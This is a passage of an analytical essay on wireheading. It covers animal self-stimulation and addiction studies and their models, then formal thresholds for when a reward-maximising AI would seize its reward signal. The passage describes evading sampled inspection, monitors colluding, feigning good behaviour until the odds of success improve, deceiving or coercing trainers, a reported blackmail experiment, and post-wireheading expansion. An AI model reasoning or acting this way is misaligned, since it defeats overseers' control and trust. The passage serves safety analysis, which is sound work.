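The mice don't obviously maximise the stimulation either. In the 2015 experiment, they changed their rate of pressing when each press delivered more or fewer bursts of light, and so controlled the total they received. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) reports something similar for dopamine cells in a neighbouring region. Unlike pressing for food, pressing for stimulation did not decline with satiation. But when the experimenters changed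 the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing in a way that suggested they were holding the rate of stimulation steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. A reward maximiser would instead try to get the highest rate it could.

### Sweet water and company

In most of these experiments, the animal can only take the reward or go without. When researchers offer an alternative, animals often choose it over the drug. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues let rats have either an intravenous dose of cocaine or water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. According to the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94 per cent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine did not change this, nor did a history of escalating cocaine use, which is a hallmark of addiction. Several rats that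 had at first strongly preferred cocaine switched to saccharin.

The rats were also willing to work for the sweet water. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an experiment in which eleven rats could get cocaine for two lever presses. The experimenters gradually raised the number of presses required for sweet water, to as much as 16 times that number, to find the point at which the rats had no preference. The paper concludes that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water.

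Company can have the same effect. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes the original set-up, in which a rat lives with a partner, learns to work for access to it, and later chooses between the partner and a drug injection. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises a 2021 study by Venniro and colleagues in which every rat chose company over cocaine unless the company came with a long delay or a punishment. Alcohol seems to be an exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger, and even after living in isolation. The reason is still unclear, but one difference from the earlier studies is how the drug entered the body.

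Saccharin is itself a false reward, since sweetness normally signals calories and saccharin has none, so these results don't prove that animals see through false rewards. Real sugar at a matching strength won just as clearly, though. Company works through the same dopamine system as drugs. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) reports that rats will stimulate themselves when the stimulation activates the cells that respond to contact with young rats. The choice studies therefore mostly compare one moderately strong reward with another, and none offers anything like a signal fixed at its maximum. The electrode is closer to that than cocaine is, and some rats starved when they had to choose between an electrode and food.

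### Redish's model: an error that learning cannot cancel

Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a family of algorithms called temporal-difference learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the return it can expect from each state $s$. After each step it works out how wrong the estimate was:

$$\delta = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the reward-prediction error, $\delta$. When things turn out better than expected, $\delta$ is positive, and the agent raises its estimate by $\nu\delta$, where $\nu$ is the learning rate. Once the estimate is right, the error is zero on average and learning stops. Recordings from monkeys showed that short bursts of activity in dopamine cells behave much like $\delta$. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, a 2026 review, calls this work seminal but adds that dopamine signals seem to vary more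 with place and context than the early account suggested.

David Redish built a model of addiction on this in a 2004 paper, *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, summarise the main assumption: a drug such as cocaine produces a surge of dopamine directly, so the brain registers a positive error however well it predicted the dose. If $D$ is the size of the surge, the error becomes

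$$\delta = \max\big(R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + D,\; D\big)$$

which can never fall below $D$. (Redish also discounts the immediate reward, which makes no difference here.) Suppose that a meal is worth 10 and nothing follows it. The estimate for the state before the meal rises to 10 and stays there. Now suppose that a drug is also worth 10 but comes with a surge of 2, and that the learning rate is 0.1. The estimate rises to 10 as before, but the error is still 2, so every further dose adds 0.2. After a hundred more doses the estimate stands at 30, and the drug still delivers only 10. The user goes on seeking a drug that keeps failing to be as good as its estimated value.

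The failure in Redish's model differs from the one Bostrom describes. Redish's addict is mistaken because the drug has corrupted the prediction error, which is supposed to correct mistakes. A wireheading agent instead tampers with the reward signal it is learning to predict, and its plan works as it predicted. If a machine clamps that signal at 1 and has a discount factor of 0.9, it learns that its situation is worth 10. This value is correct, so the error goes to zero and the estimate stops rising.

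The model also doesn't fully fit the animal results. Taken literally, it implies that enough doses will make an animal value any such drug more than any ordinary reward. But Lenoir's rats still chose saccharin after taking increasing amounts of cocaine, and only about a fifth of animals keep taking cocaine when they are punished for it. Redish's mechanism may well contribute to addiction, but something else has to explain why most animals don't become addicted.

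### Wanting and liking

Unlike a wirehead in fiction, who is in bliss, a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its brain may not be enjoying itself. Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the pull towards it. Wanting shows in how hard an animal works for a reward and how strongly it reacts to anything it associates with that reward. Liking and wanting usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, and people who can't stop taking a drug often say that they no longer enjoy it.

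Dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting than with pleasure. According to *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* (2006), most experts agree that some aspects of reward, such as euphoria, do not depend on dopamine. Even mice that lack it come to prefer a place where they have received morphine. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* (2026) outlines the theory of incentive sensitisation, which holds that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive. Under this theory, the sight of a syringe or a bar makes the user want the drug more and more, even if the drug becomes no more pleasant.

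A brain therefore has no single quantity that corresponds to a machine's reward signal. A reinforcement learning agent like the one in Bostrom's example receives one number, which trains it and which it also aims to maximise. In an animal, several systems perform these functions, and an electrode or a drug can affect them separately. The mice with the laser may have been driving something closer to $\delta$, or to wanting, rather than deliberately seeking pleasure. The argument about machines doesn't depend on pleasure, so the objection that a machine cannot enjoy its reward does not refute it.

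### Snakes on drugs

Behzadan and colleagues set out to produce something like addiction in a reinforcement learning agent. They used the game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, eats seeds and grows longer, and dies if it runs into the wall or itself. They added a second item, a "drug". A seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one unit longer. The drug gave $k$ times as much reward but made the snake $u$ units longer, which made the rest of the game harder. They call an agent addicted if it takes the drug even though the state that follows is worth less than the state it could otherwise have reached. On an $n \times n$ grid with a snake of starting length $L_0$, they derive a condition that guarantees this:

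$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

They also require $k/u < 1$, so that a game spent on the drug would bring in less total reward than one spent on seeds.

Behzadan and colleagues trained agents on an 8 × 8 grid, with a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. The drug had no effect in the first setting. In the second, $k$ was 1.5 and $u$ was 4, and in the third, $k$ was 6 and $u$ was 8. Agents in the first setting scored highest, while the others stopped improving at lower scores. The researchers present this as evidence that addictive wireheading is feasible in such agents.

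The agents in the two drug settings ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant, so saying they became fixed on the drug is an overstatement. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy that more exploration would have fixed. The third setting does not meet both of their conditions, although they say it does. The left side of the inequality comes to about 5.6 and the right side to 60. To satisfy it, a drug would have had to be worth more than 55 seeds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still appear without it, but the experiment does not test the condition.

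The design also has a problem. The snake's drug is a large reward followed by a later penalty, whereas Redish's produces an error that learning cannot cancel. If an agent correctly calculates that the snake's drug brings the higher discounted return, it is right to take it, by its own objective. The snake also doesn't tamper with its reward process, since the game gives exactly the rewards its programmers specified. The experiment is about impatience, which if anything makes an agent less likely to tamper when tampering takes time.

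### What a machine could do that a rat cannot

The comparison supports the basic premise of Bostrom's argument. Evolution gave animals an internal signal that normally tracks food, sex and company. An experimenter can trigger this signal with an electrode without providing any of these things, and the animal will work for the signal. It doesn't need a false belief about food or an intention to cheat anyone. People do something similar by ordinary means. Yampolskiy's examples include contraception, which separates the pleasure of sex from the reproduction it evolved to promote.

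The largest difference is in access to the reward. Olds implanted the rat's electrode and wired it to a pedal, which the rat found by accident and learned to press after the first shocks. Yampolskiy points out that people and other animals have not normally had direct access to their own reward function, whether in their DNA or in their nerves. They reach it through things in the world, so they have to keep dealing with the world. An addict, for example, still has to secure a supply, which takes planning (and bears on whether an AI that fixed its own reward at the maximum would be harmless). Bostrom notes that an animal or a human may do all sorts of things to bring about a desired state of mind, but a digital mind with full control of its internal state can simply set that state, which makes the outside means superfluous. Full control is an assumption about the machine, though. A program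 whose reward arrives from a locked computer elsewhere would be closer to the rat's position until it found a way in.

Tolerance weakens the comparison with drugs more than the comparison with brain stimulation, so the electrode is again a better model of the machine than the drug. Lüscher and colleagues note that long use of a drug may raise the level of stimulation the brain needs to register a reward, so the same dose has less effect. A number in a memory cell doesn't lose its effect in this way, and electrodes don't seem to lose much of theirs either. Olds's rats kept stimulating themselves at the same rate for an hour a day over several months.

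A more important difference is that a rat has competing drives, such as hunger and tiredness. Olds found that a rat's appetite for brain stimulation often changed with its basic drives, as its appetite for ordinary rewards does. No single signal can permanently satisfy all its needs. If a machine's only final goal was to maximise one number, then once it controlled that number it would have no reason to attend to the rest of the world except to protect the number. The comparison with rats can't show whether a trained system will have such a goal.

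Finally, many people say they would refuse the electrode even if it worked perfectly and had no side effects. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point with his "experience machine", a device that would let people leave everyday life for a simulated one that seemed better. People who refuse are judging the future by what they care about now. They dislike the thought of being happy but no longer interested in their children or their work, although they know they would not mind once the electrode was in use. A rat cannot make this judgement in advance, because it learns about the stimulation only by receiving it.

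A reward maximiser can judge the outcome in advance, as the agent in Aslanides's maze did. But when it judges the future by its present values, it approves of the wire, because reward is all it values. The human refusal therefore gives no reason to expect such a machine to hold back. It does show that a mind can understand exactly how to flood its own reward system and decide against it, provided that it wants something other than reward. Some proposed designs try to build agents that judge their futures in the same way.

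## Why does paying for good behaviour stop working once the agent is powerful?

An agent that wants only reward can still do useful work if its trainer ties the reward to the actions people want from it. The trainer then only has to recognise good results and reward them. The agent doesn't have to share the trainer's aims, just as a plumber who is paid for a job doesn't have to care about the customer's bathroom.

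Bostrom objects that the agent would behave well only as a means to reward. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this kind of motive with tax returns. Filing them is an instrumental goal for most people, because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. Applied to a reward maximiser, the objection in *Superintelligence* runs as follows:

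1. The agent's only final goal is its future reward signal.
2. As long as the trainer controls the signal, the agent gets the most reward by pleasing the trainer, so it does.
3. Pleasing the trainer is therefore only an instrumental goal, and the agent will drop it if something else brings more reward.
4. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to override all opposition, can seize the reward mechanism, and nobody can stop it.
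5. Seizing the mechanism brings more reward than pleasing the trainer, because the agent can then hold the signal at its maximum.
6. The agent therefore seizes the mechanism, and the trainer has nothing left to pay it with.

As the agent gains power, it still wants reward, but it has more ways to get it. With a decisive strategic advantage, it would be certain to succeed if it tried to seize its reward signal. A weaker agent has to consider what happens if it fails, but an attempt may be worthwhile with far less power than that.

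### How good do the odds have to be?

Suppose that good behaviour pays $w$ per step, that the signal can go no higher than $r_{\max}$, and that an attempt to seize it succeeds with probability $p$. Success is immediate and permanent, and failure ends all reward. The two options are then worth

$$V_{\text{comply}} = \frac{w}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{seize}} = \frac{p\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the agent makes the attempt when $p > w/r_{\max}$. If good behaviour pays 0.8 per step, the maximum is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, complying is worth 80 and an attempt is worth $100p$. The agent therefore works for the trainer as long as its chance of success is below 0.8, and attempts seizure above that. The discount factor cancels out, so patience makes no difference here.

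The calculation assumes that the trainer notices every failed attempt. If the trainer notices only a fraction $q$ of them, and the agent goes on earning its usual pay after the others, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{q\,w}{r_{\max}-w}$$

With the same reward for good behaviour and a trainer who notices one in four failed attempts, the agent needs only an even chance of success to make seizing its reward signal worthwhile. If the trainer never notices failed attempts, any chance of success is enough.

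An agent's attitude to risk also matters. A comment on *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* suggests that risk-averse AIs would prefer a smaller guaranteed amount of resources to a plausible chance of taking over. If an agent valued the square root of its return, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.8 to about 0.89. But an agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral by definition, so this protection requires a different goal from the one Bostrom describes.

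### Higher pay and penalties

If the trainer gives higher rewards for good behaviour, the agent needs a better chance of success before seizing the reward signal is worthwhile. At 0.95 per step, out of a maximum of 1, it needs a 95 per cent chance, and at the maximum it has nothing to gain from seizure. But the trainer also uses differences in reward to teach the agent which work is better. An agent that gets the maximum for every acceptable job has no reason to do better.

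Another option is to punish failed attempts. If a failure costs the agent $L$ instead of leaving it with nothing, the threshold in the example becomes

$$p = \frac{80+L}{100+L}$$

A penalty worth −100 raises the threshold to 0.9. This is the largest penalty the trainer can give on a scale from −1 to 1, because it means holding the signal at −1 for ever. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would require a penalty of −1,900, far more than that scale allows. No finite penalty can raise the threshold to 1, because an agent that is certain to succeed will never receive it.

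Penalties may also teach an agent to avoid detection. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the term "restrictive deterrence" from criminology, where it describes offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but hid its intent. If a penalty has this effect on a reward maximiser, it lowers $q$, the fraction of failed attempts that the trainer notices. This reduces the threshold that the penalty was meant to raise.

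A penalty also has to affect something the agent cares about. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and carried on as before. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than something to avoid. A trainer who is wrong about what an agent wants may therefore be threatening it with something that doesn't matter to it. This doesn't show that a reward maximiser would ignore lost reward, since reward is the one thing it cares about.

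In an essay on controlling the options open to AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is very wary of punishment on moral and practical grounds. He prefers to make cooperation more attractive.

### The trainer who might stop paying

The argument so far assumes that the trainer will always reward good behaviour, which no real trainer can promise. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the operator may change their mind, raise the standard, fail to notice that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. For the AI, these risks together might exceed the risk of trying to seize the reward mechanism.

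Suppose that the trainer pays $r$ per step, but that after each payment there is a probability $h$ that the payments stop for good. The chance that the trainer is still paying after $k$ further steps is $(1-h)^k$, so compliance is worth

$$V_{\text{comply}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (1-h)^k r = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With full reward, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk per step, this comes to $1/(1-0.9801)$, or 50.25. A successful seizure is still worth 100, so the threshold falls to about 0.5. The agent needs much less favourable odds than when it got 0.8 with certainty, even though the trainer now gives the maximum reward. This is because the risk accumulates, and after 100 steps the chance that the trainer is still giving the reward is only 37 per cent.

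The table gives the chance of success above which the agent attempts seizure, even though the trainer offers full pay.

| Discount factor | 0.1% risk per step | 1% risk per step | 5% risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Patience matters again, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to distant steps, by which time the trainer may have stopped rewarding it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would risk all its future reward on a one-in-ten chance of seizing the reward signal rather than accept a 1 per cent risk of interruption at each step.

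These thresholds assume that a successful seizure removes the risk. If the agent expected people to retake the mechanism at the same rate of 1 per cent per step, seizure would be worth no more than 50.25 either, and full reward would again be enough to keep the agent working. A decisive strategic advantage matters so much to Bostrom's argument because it lets the agent keep what it has taken, as well as making an attempt more likely to succeed.

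In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) derives thresholds for a similar choice between confronting humans and complying with them. The thresholds depend on the discount factor, the probability of shutdown and the cost of confrontation. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown probability of 0.01, Saklakov finds that the incentive to take over can be strong unless the cost of confrontation is very high. In the example above, an agent certain to succeed would gain 49.75 from seizure, so that cost would have to be at least 49.75 to deter it.

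Saklakov also models the situation as a game between the agent and a human policymaker. If the agent gains from confrontation, or even breaks even, no stable cooperative arrangement exists, because a rational human who foresees this will shut the agent down first. If the agent would lose from confrontation, the two can coexist. This suggests that trust could break down through a feedback loop. A nervous trainer is more likely to stop the agent, which increases $h$ and makes seizure worthwhile at lower odds of success, and that gives the trainer more reason to be nervous.

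### Tokens that the agent cannot forge

Bostrom suggests making the agent impatient. In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment* (2025), Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to receive "cryptographic reward tokens". These are secret strings of numbers that its builders generate in advance and give out at a steady rate. The AI can't produce them by wireheading, since its motivation system accepts only the real strings. Guards can quickly destroy the store if the AI tries to seize it.

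The AI gets 99 per cent of its maximum utility from the first token, 99 per cent of what remains from the second, and so on, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.01 per token. Bostrom supposes that cooperating keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1 per cent, while defecting raises it to at least 2 per cent. If losing a token also ends the supply, cooperation is worth more than $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$ even if no second token arrives, while defection is worth at most 0.98 even if success brings every token in the store. The AI therefore cooperates, although the guaranteed margin is only 0.0001.

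The scheme depends on the AI's estimates of both risks. If it thought the operator had a 3 per cent chance of failing to deliver and the guards had only a 2 per cent chance of stopping a theft, the calculation could favour theft. Bostrom also points out that the scheme assumes the operator can tell whether the AI's results are in human interests. And it would be hard to get long projects out of an agent that cares almost entirely about the next token. The operator could give each token at the end of a long project, but then the agent would also have a long time to plan a theft.

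### Guarding the reward channel

The trainer can reduce the chance of success, $p$, rather than change what success or failure is worth. Locked rooms, separate computers and human inspectors all lower $p$, perhaps close to zero for a weak agent.

Guards can rarely check everything an AI does, and Carlsmith points out that inspecting a sample of its actions gives little protection if it needs only a few to succeed. If the trainer inspects one action in ten at random and seizure takes five actions, the chance that all five escape inspection is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent. That is too low for the agent that needs an 80 per cent chance, but high enough for the one whose threshold has fallen to 50 per cent. Inspection can also be too slow, because an AI may complete all its bad actions before anyone looks at the first.

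Carlsmith sees the central difficulty as the possibility that a more capable AI might use strategies humans could not have thought of, or could not recognise while they were under way. Guarding against such strategies probably requires better-than-human help, and the obvious source is another AI. If the trainer can't trust this second AI either, the two may collude.

Rewarding an AI for reporting another's misbehaviour may help. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a reward-seeking system that monitors a copy of itself. The monitor has no straightforward reason to cover for the copy, because it is rewarded for reporting misbehaviour and not for the copy's success. This stops working once the copy is capable enough to make attacks so subtle that the trainer would not recognise them as misbehaviour, since the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward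 for reporting them. The copy might also persuade the monitor that it will give it a larger reward after taking over.

### Why good conduct is weak evidence

Years of honest work don't show that an agent can safely be given more freedom. A reward maximiser below its threshold works honestly because honest work earns it the most reward, so its record would look the same as that of an agent that would never seize anything.

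The agent may keep working after it passes the threshold. Suppose good behaviour earns a reward of 0.8 per step with certainty, and the agent's chance of success is 85 per cent but will rise to 99 per cent in ten steps. An immediate attempt is worth 85. Working for ten more steps and then making the attempt is worth about 97, so the agent waits and behaves perfectly in the meantime. In a passage quoted in Danaher's summary for the IEET, Bostrom describes an AI that finds out what its programmers meant so that it can pretend to care about it. This pretence makes the programmers less likely to shut the AI down or change its goal before it is strong enough to resist.

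In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) reach a related conclusion without assuming that the system has a hidden goal. They compare a policy that always follows a rule with one that follows it only when it expects to be scored. Their example is an email agent that must not disclose private messages. It discloses none while somebody reviews its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation. If the two policies behave identically in every scored episode, training gives them the same score and changes them in the same way, so it can't favour the policy the trainer wants.

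Trainers can stage tests that look unsupervised, but Baum and colleagues reply that a staged test is still a scored episode. It widens the range of situations in which good behaviour is rewarded, but the system can learn to tell such tests from real use. A successful seizure of the reward signal is the extreme case, because the trainer no longer controls the score and cannot use it to correct the system.

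Some evidence suggests that current systems behave differently when they think the stakes are real. *SurvAIval* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents for self-preservation, cites an earlier experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 an opportunity for blackmail. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of samples where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. The samples were grouped by the model's own statements rather than by random assignment, so something else may explain part of the difference.

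However, the argument doesn't show that every well-behaved system is waiting for its chance. Baum and colleagues don't take a position on which of their two policies training tends to produce. A bias towards simplicity would favour the policy that always complies, because it doesn't need to detect whether it is being scored. Danaher adds that Bostrom's assumptions about a sudden turn against humans carry "significant epistemic costs". One is that if good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, it is hard to see how a safe system could show that it is safe.

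There may be a better test for one kind of reward seeker. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode (the set of actions that share one reward) has no reason to wait, so it should set its reward to the maximum even if it knows the developers may then refuse to deploy it. The test requires the AI to believe the offer, and developers who punish it for accepting will teach it to refuse.

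### The trainer is part of the reward process

The reward process includes the people who give feedback, so an agent that deceives or threatens its trainer is seizing that process just as much as one that breaks into the computer that receives the scores. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with any goal has an instrumental incentive to modify human enforcement if it stands between the agent and that goal.

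If an agent has little access to hardware but is good with language, the trainer may be the easiest part of the reward mechanism to take over. Locks and separate computers don't stop the agent from deceiving the trainer, who has to read its work to judge it. Failed deception is also less risky for the agent than a failed break-in. The trainer will recognise the break-in as an attack, but may take a false claim for an honest mistake, in which case the agent can keep working for full reward.

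Checking more carefully doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the agent can adapt to the pattern of checks. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a related case. A company wants its model to look as reliable in a user's field as it advertises, and the user, who doesn't know how reliable it is there, checks some of its answers. In this setting, no pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the best policy. If the user checks at a constant rate, the best policy is to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what the user already believes. If the user checks surprising answers often enough compared with the rest, every optimal policy involves telling the user what they already believe on at least some questions, even though agreement itself isn't rewarded.

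Their model describes how a company chooses a reporting policy, not an agent that maximises its own reward signal. But a trainer who rewards answers that pass inspection is in a similar position to the user. The reward depends on how the answers look under the trainer's particular checks, which is not quite the same as whether they are true.

### Byrnes's reward button

Byrnes examines the simplest form of the proposal, in which the programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall and press it a few times while the AI watches. He has in mind a future AI that learns and plans roughly as a brain does, and he thinks it would come to want the button pressed much as a person comes to want an addictive drug. The programmers can then offer to press it in return for a working app or a better solar cell.

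Byrnes calls paying an AI with presses of a reward button a "terrible plan", because the AI will want to seize the button and stop people from interfering with it, and sooner or later will be able to. He analyses the plan because people will be tempted to try it and it might be of some use as one stage of a larger plan. In his main example, the AI gets an account containing $100,000, and its owner promises to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. The owner waits a year before pressing, and uses the time to look for law-breaking and any other "funny business". This takes competent lawyers and accountants, but no special skill in supervising AI. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make a billion dollars on its own could probably also get hold of the button, and suggests a smaller project as a more realistic case.

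The owner could also ask the AI for a better way to align AI systems and reward it for a convincing answer. The AI might produce a plan that sounded convincing but didn't work, which is a serious danger because experts already disagree about what a good plan would look like. Byrnes suggests having two copies debate the plan and rewarding the more persuasive one. But both copies would gain from taking control of the buttons, so they would have a reason to cooperate against the owner. He expects that the AI would find it easier to escape the set-up than to solve the alignment problem and explain the solution to a human.

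The AI in Byrnes's scheme wants a person to press the button, which is an event in the world, and may not want the reward signal itself. He compares this to eating when hungry, which brings reward but isn't done out of a desire for reward. Such an AI might have no interest in writing numbers into its own memory. The scheme still fails in the same way as Bostrom's example, because the AI could force or manipulate people into pressing the button.

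One reader doubted the AI would keep wanting the button as it became more intelligent, since human addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that people have many competing drives, whereas the programmers could remove the AI's other drives before introducing the button. Another reader thought an AI might be worse than an addict, because reward could make it more capable over time, while drugs usually make people less capable.

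A third reader was more favourable to the general idea because training AIs to seek reward might lower the risk of schemes with long-term aims. Reward seekers may also be easier to manage, especially if each cares only about its current episode. A fourth suggested rewarding the AI directly for each task, so that it would value the work itself instead of doing it for payment. Byrnes agreed that this would be much better, but expected it to be harder than it sounds. An AI rewarded for apparent success may come to value seeming to complete the task, and one punished for misbehaviour may learn only that getting caught is bad.

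Byrnes develops this worry in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, also from 2025, arguing that almost every reward function in the published research will eventually lead to AI that pretends to be docile while looking for opportunities to misbehave. A commenter on the post replied that seeking power is worthwhile only if it increases reward within the period that training counts, which is currently short. The commenter accepted that training might accidentally produce longer-term desires, but thought this supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed".

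### Where payment works

The commenter's point about time can be put in numbers. Suppose that an episode lasts $T$ steps, that the agent cares equally about each of them and not at all about anything later, and that seizure takes $d$ steps without pay. Even if success is certain, seizure is better only when $T - d > wT$, or

$$T > \frac{d}{1 - w/r_{\max}}$$

with $r_{\max} = 1$. At a pay of 0.8, an agent that needs ten steps to seize the mechanism will not try unless the episode is longer than 50 steps. Short tasks can therefore keep even a fairly capable agent at work. *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same point about human disempowerment, which is unlikely to be the best strategy for an AI whose episode consists of building a single training environment, but much more plausible if the AI regards its entire deployment as one episode.

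An agent that cares only about reward is also easy to satisfy. The trainer may be able to give it the maximum reward just by storing a number, whereas an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would compete with people for materials. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* therefore proposes "satiating" reward-seeking systems by giving them most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate, which leaves them less reason to rebel. A satiated system that also wants to help may be able to concentrate on the work instead of its score. Redwood Research considers the idea speculative and warns that satiation might make the systems less useful or strengthen any larger ambitions they have.

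Carlsmith likewise thinks that rewarding cooperation is most promising for AIs that are not yet in a strong position to take power. Trainers can offer them things almost any agent would find useful, such as computing time, and short-term rewards are easier to make credible than promises about the distant future. A very dominant AI could get any such reward more effectively by taking control, so he doesn't expect rewards alone to achieve much in that case. They might still help if safeguards blocked many of the AI's options or if its motives were only partly bad.

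Even a weak agent does only the work that its trainer can check. Redwood Research expects such systems to produce what it calls "Potemkin work", which looks good by every available measure but may otherwise be poor. This is a particular problem for AI safety research, where quality is hard to measure. Another weakness is that if a small reward is enough to make the agent cooperate, other people can offer it too. A thief or a hostile AI can win the agent over by credibly promising more reward than the trainer does, without the agent having to seize anything itself.

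Redwood Research expects payment to stop working eventually even for unambitious reward seekers. Humans are unpredictable, so taking control may be a more reliable way for a sufficiently capable AI to secure its reward than depending on them, even if it seeks only a little. In the formula for the unreliable trainer, this is the case where $r$ is already at its maximum and $h$ is small but not zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of one in a thousand per step, the maximum reward keeps the agent working until its chance of a successful and lasting seizure reaches 91 per cent.

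## Would an agent that had clamped its reward be harmless?

An agent that has fixed its reward signal at the maximum seems to have all the reward it can get. It might just keep collecting reward and ignore everyone, which would disappoint its owners without putting anyone in danger.

The best-known version of this view is a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, reported in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a 2018 post on Jason Kottke's blog. Bach was answering warnings like Bostrom's. His "theorem", named after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*, is that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". By this reasoning, an AI told to make paperclips would not turn the Earth into paperclips, because changing the count is much easier. Bostrom describes a similar view in *Superintelligence*, in which the AI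 resembles a heroin addict who has lost interest in the outside world.

There is a serious argument that a reward-maximising AI would tamper with its reward rather than try to conquer the world. Conquest is slow and might fail, whereas altering a number is quick and might require bribing only one technician. For almost any catastrophic plan, the AI can find a way to wirehead that is faster and more likely to work.

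But the words "bother" and "harder" imply that the AI dislikes effort. People do, but effort matters to a reward maximiser only if it reduces the reward. The comparison also presents the two plans as alternatives, but the agent could clamp the signal first and then consider what else is worth doing.

The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a different reassurance, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 12*. Pinker thinks that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom can accept this, because his argument requires only a machine that wants its reward to continue, not one that enjoys power.

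### Bostrom's reply

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that even a junkie takes steps to secure a supply of the drug. A wireheaded AI would likewise try to maximise its expected future reward, and collecting the reward might take almost none of its time or intelligence. It could use the rest to strengthen or prolong the signal, or to reduce the risk of interruption. Bostrom gives the example of adding a backup system, because one more could always be useful. If the AI ran out of ideas for protecting its reward, it could build more computers to look for new ideas.

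Nick Bostrom concludes that wireheading leads to unlimited expansion if the agent maximises utility and has a decisive strategic advantage. He calls this outcome infrastructure profusion. The agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and leaves no room for anything people value, even if it bears them no ill will.

The formula for a trainer who might stop paying also describes this agent. If the signal stands at 1 and each step carries a probability $h$ that something ends it for good, the agent's expected return is

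$$V(h) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

The table shows what a discount factor of 0.99 implies for an agent that cuts the risk tenfold, then tenfold again. The last column gives the highest chance of losing everything at once that the agent would accept to make the cut.

| Cut in risk per step | Value before | Value after | Gain | Highest acceptable chance of immediate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 50.25 | 90.99 | 40.74 | 45% |
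| 0.1% to 0.01% | 90.99 | 99.02 | 8.03 | 8% |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 99.02 | 99.90 | 0.88 | 0.9% |

Each tenfold cut in risk adds less to the return than the one before, because less risk remains to remove, but the gain never reaches zero. A cut of a fixed size adds more to the return as the agent gets safer, because the agent is more likely to survive long enough to benefit. Cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent adds about 0.25, while cutting it from 0.01 per cent to zero adds 0.98.

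The first row is the most worrying for people, because an agent that has just clamped its signal is probably in that position. Its owners will notice that it has stopped working and will want to repair it or switch it off, which makes them the main threat to its reward. At a risk of 1 per cent per step, the agent would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate defeat to cut that risk to a tenth. It could also keep working for a while to avoid suspicion. Ring and Orseau's mortal agent is a formal example of the same self-preservation motive, since it behaved exactly like an agent that cared only about preserving its own code.

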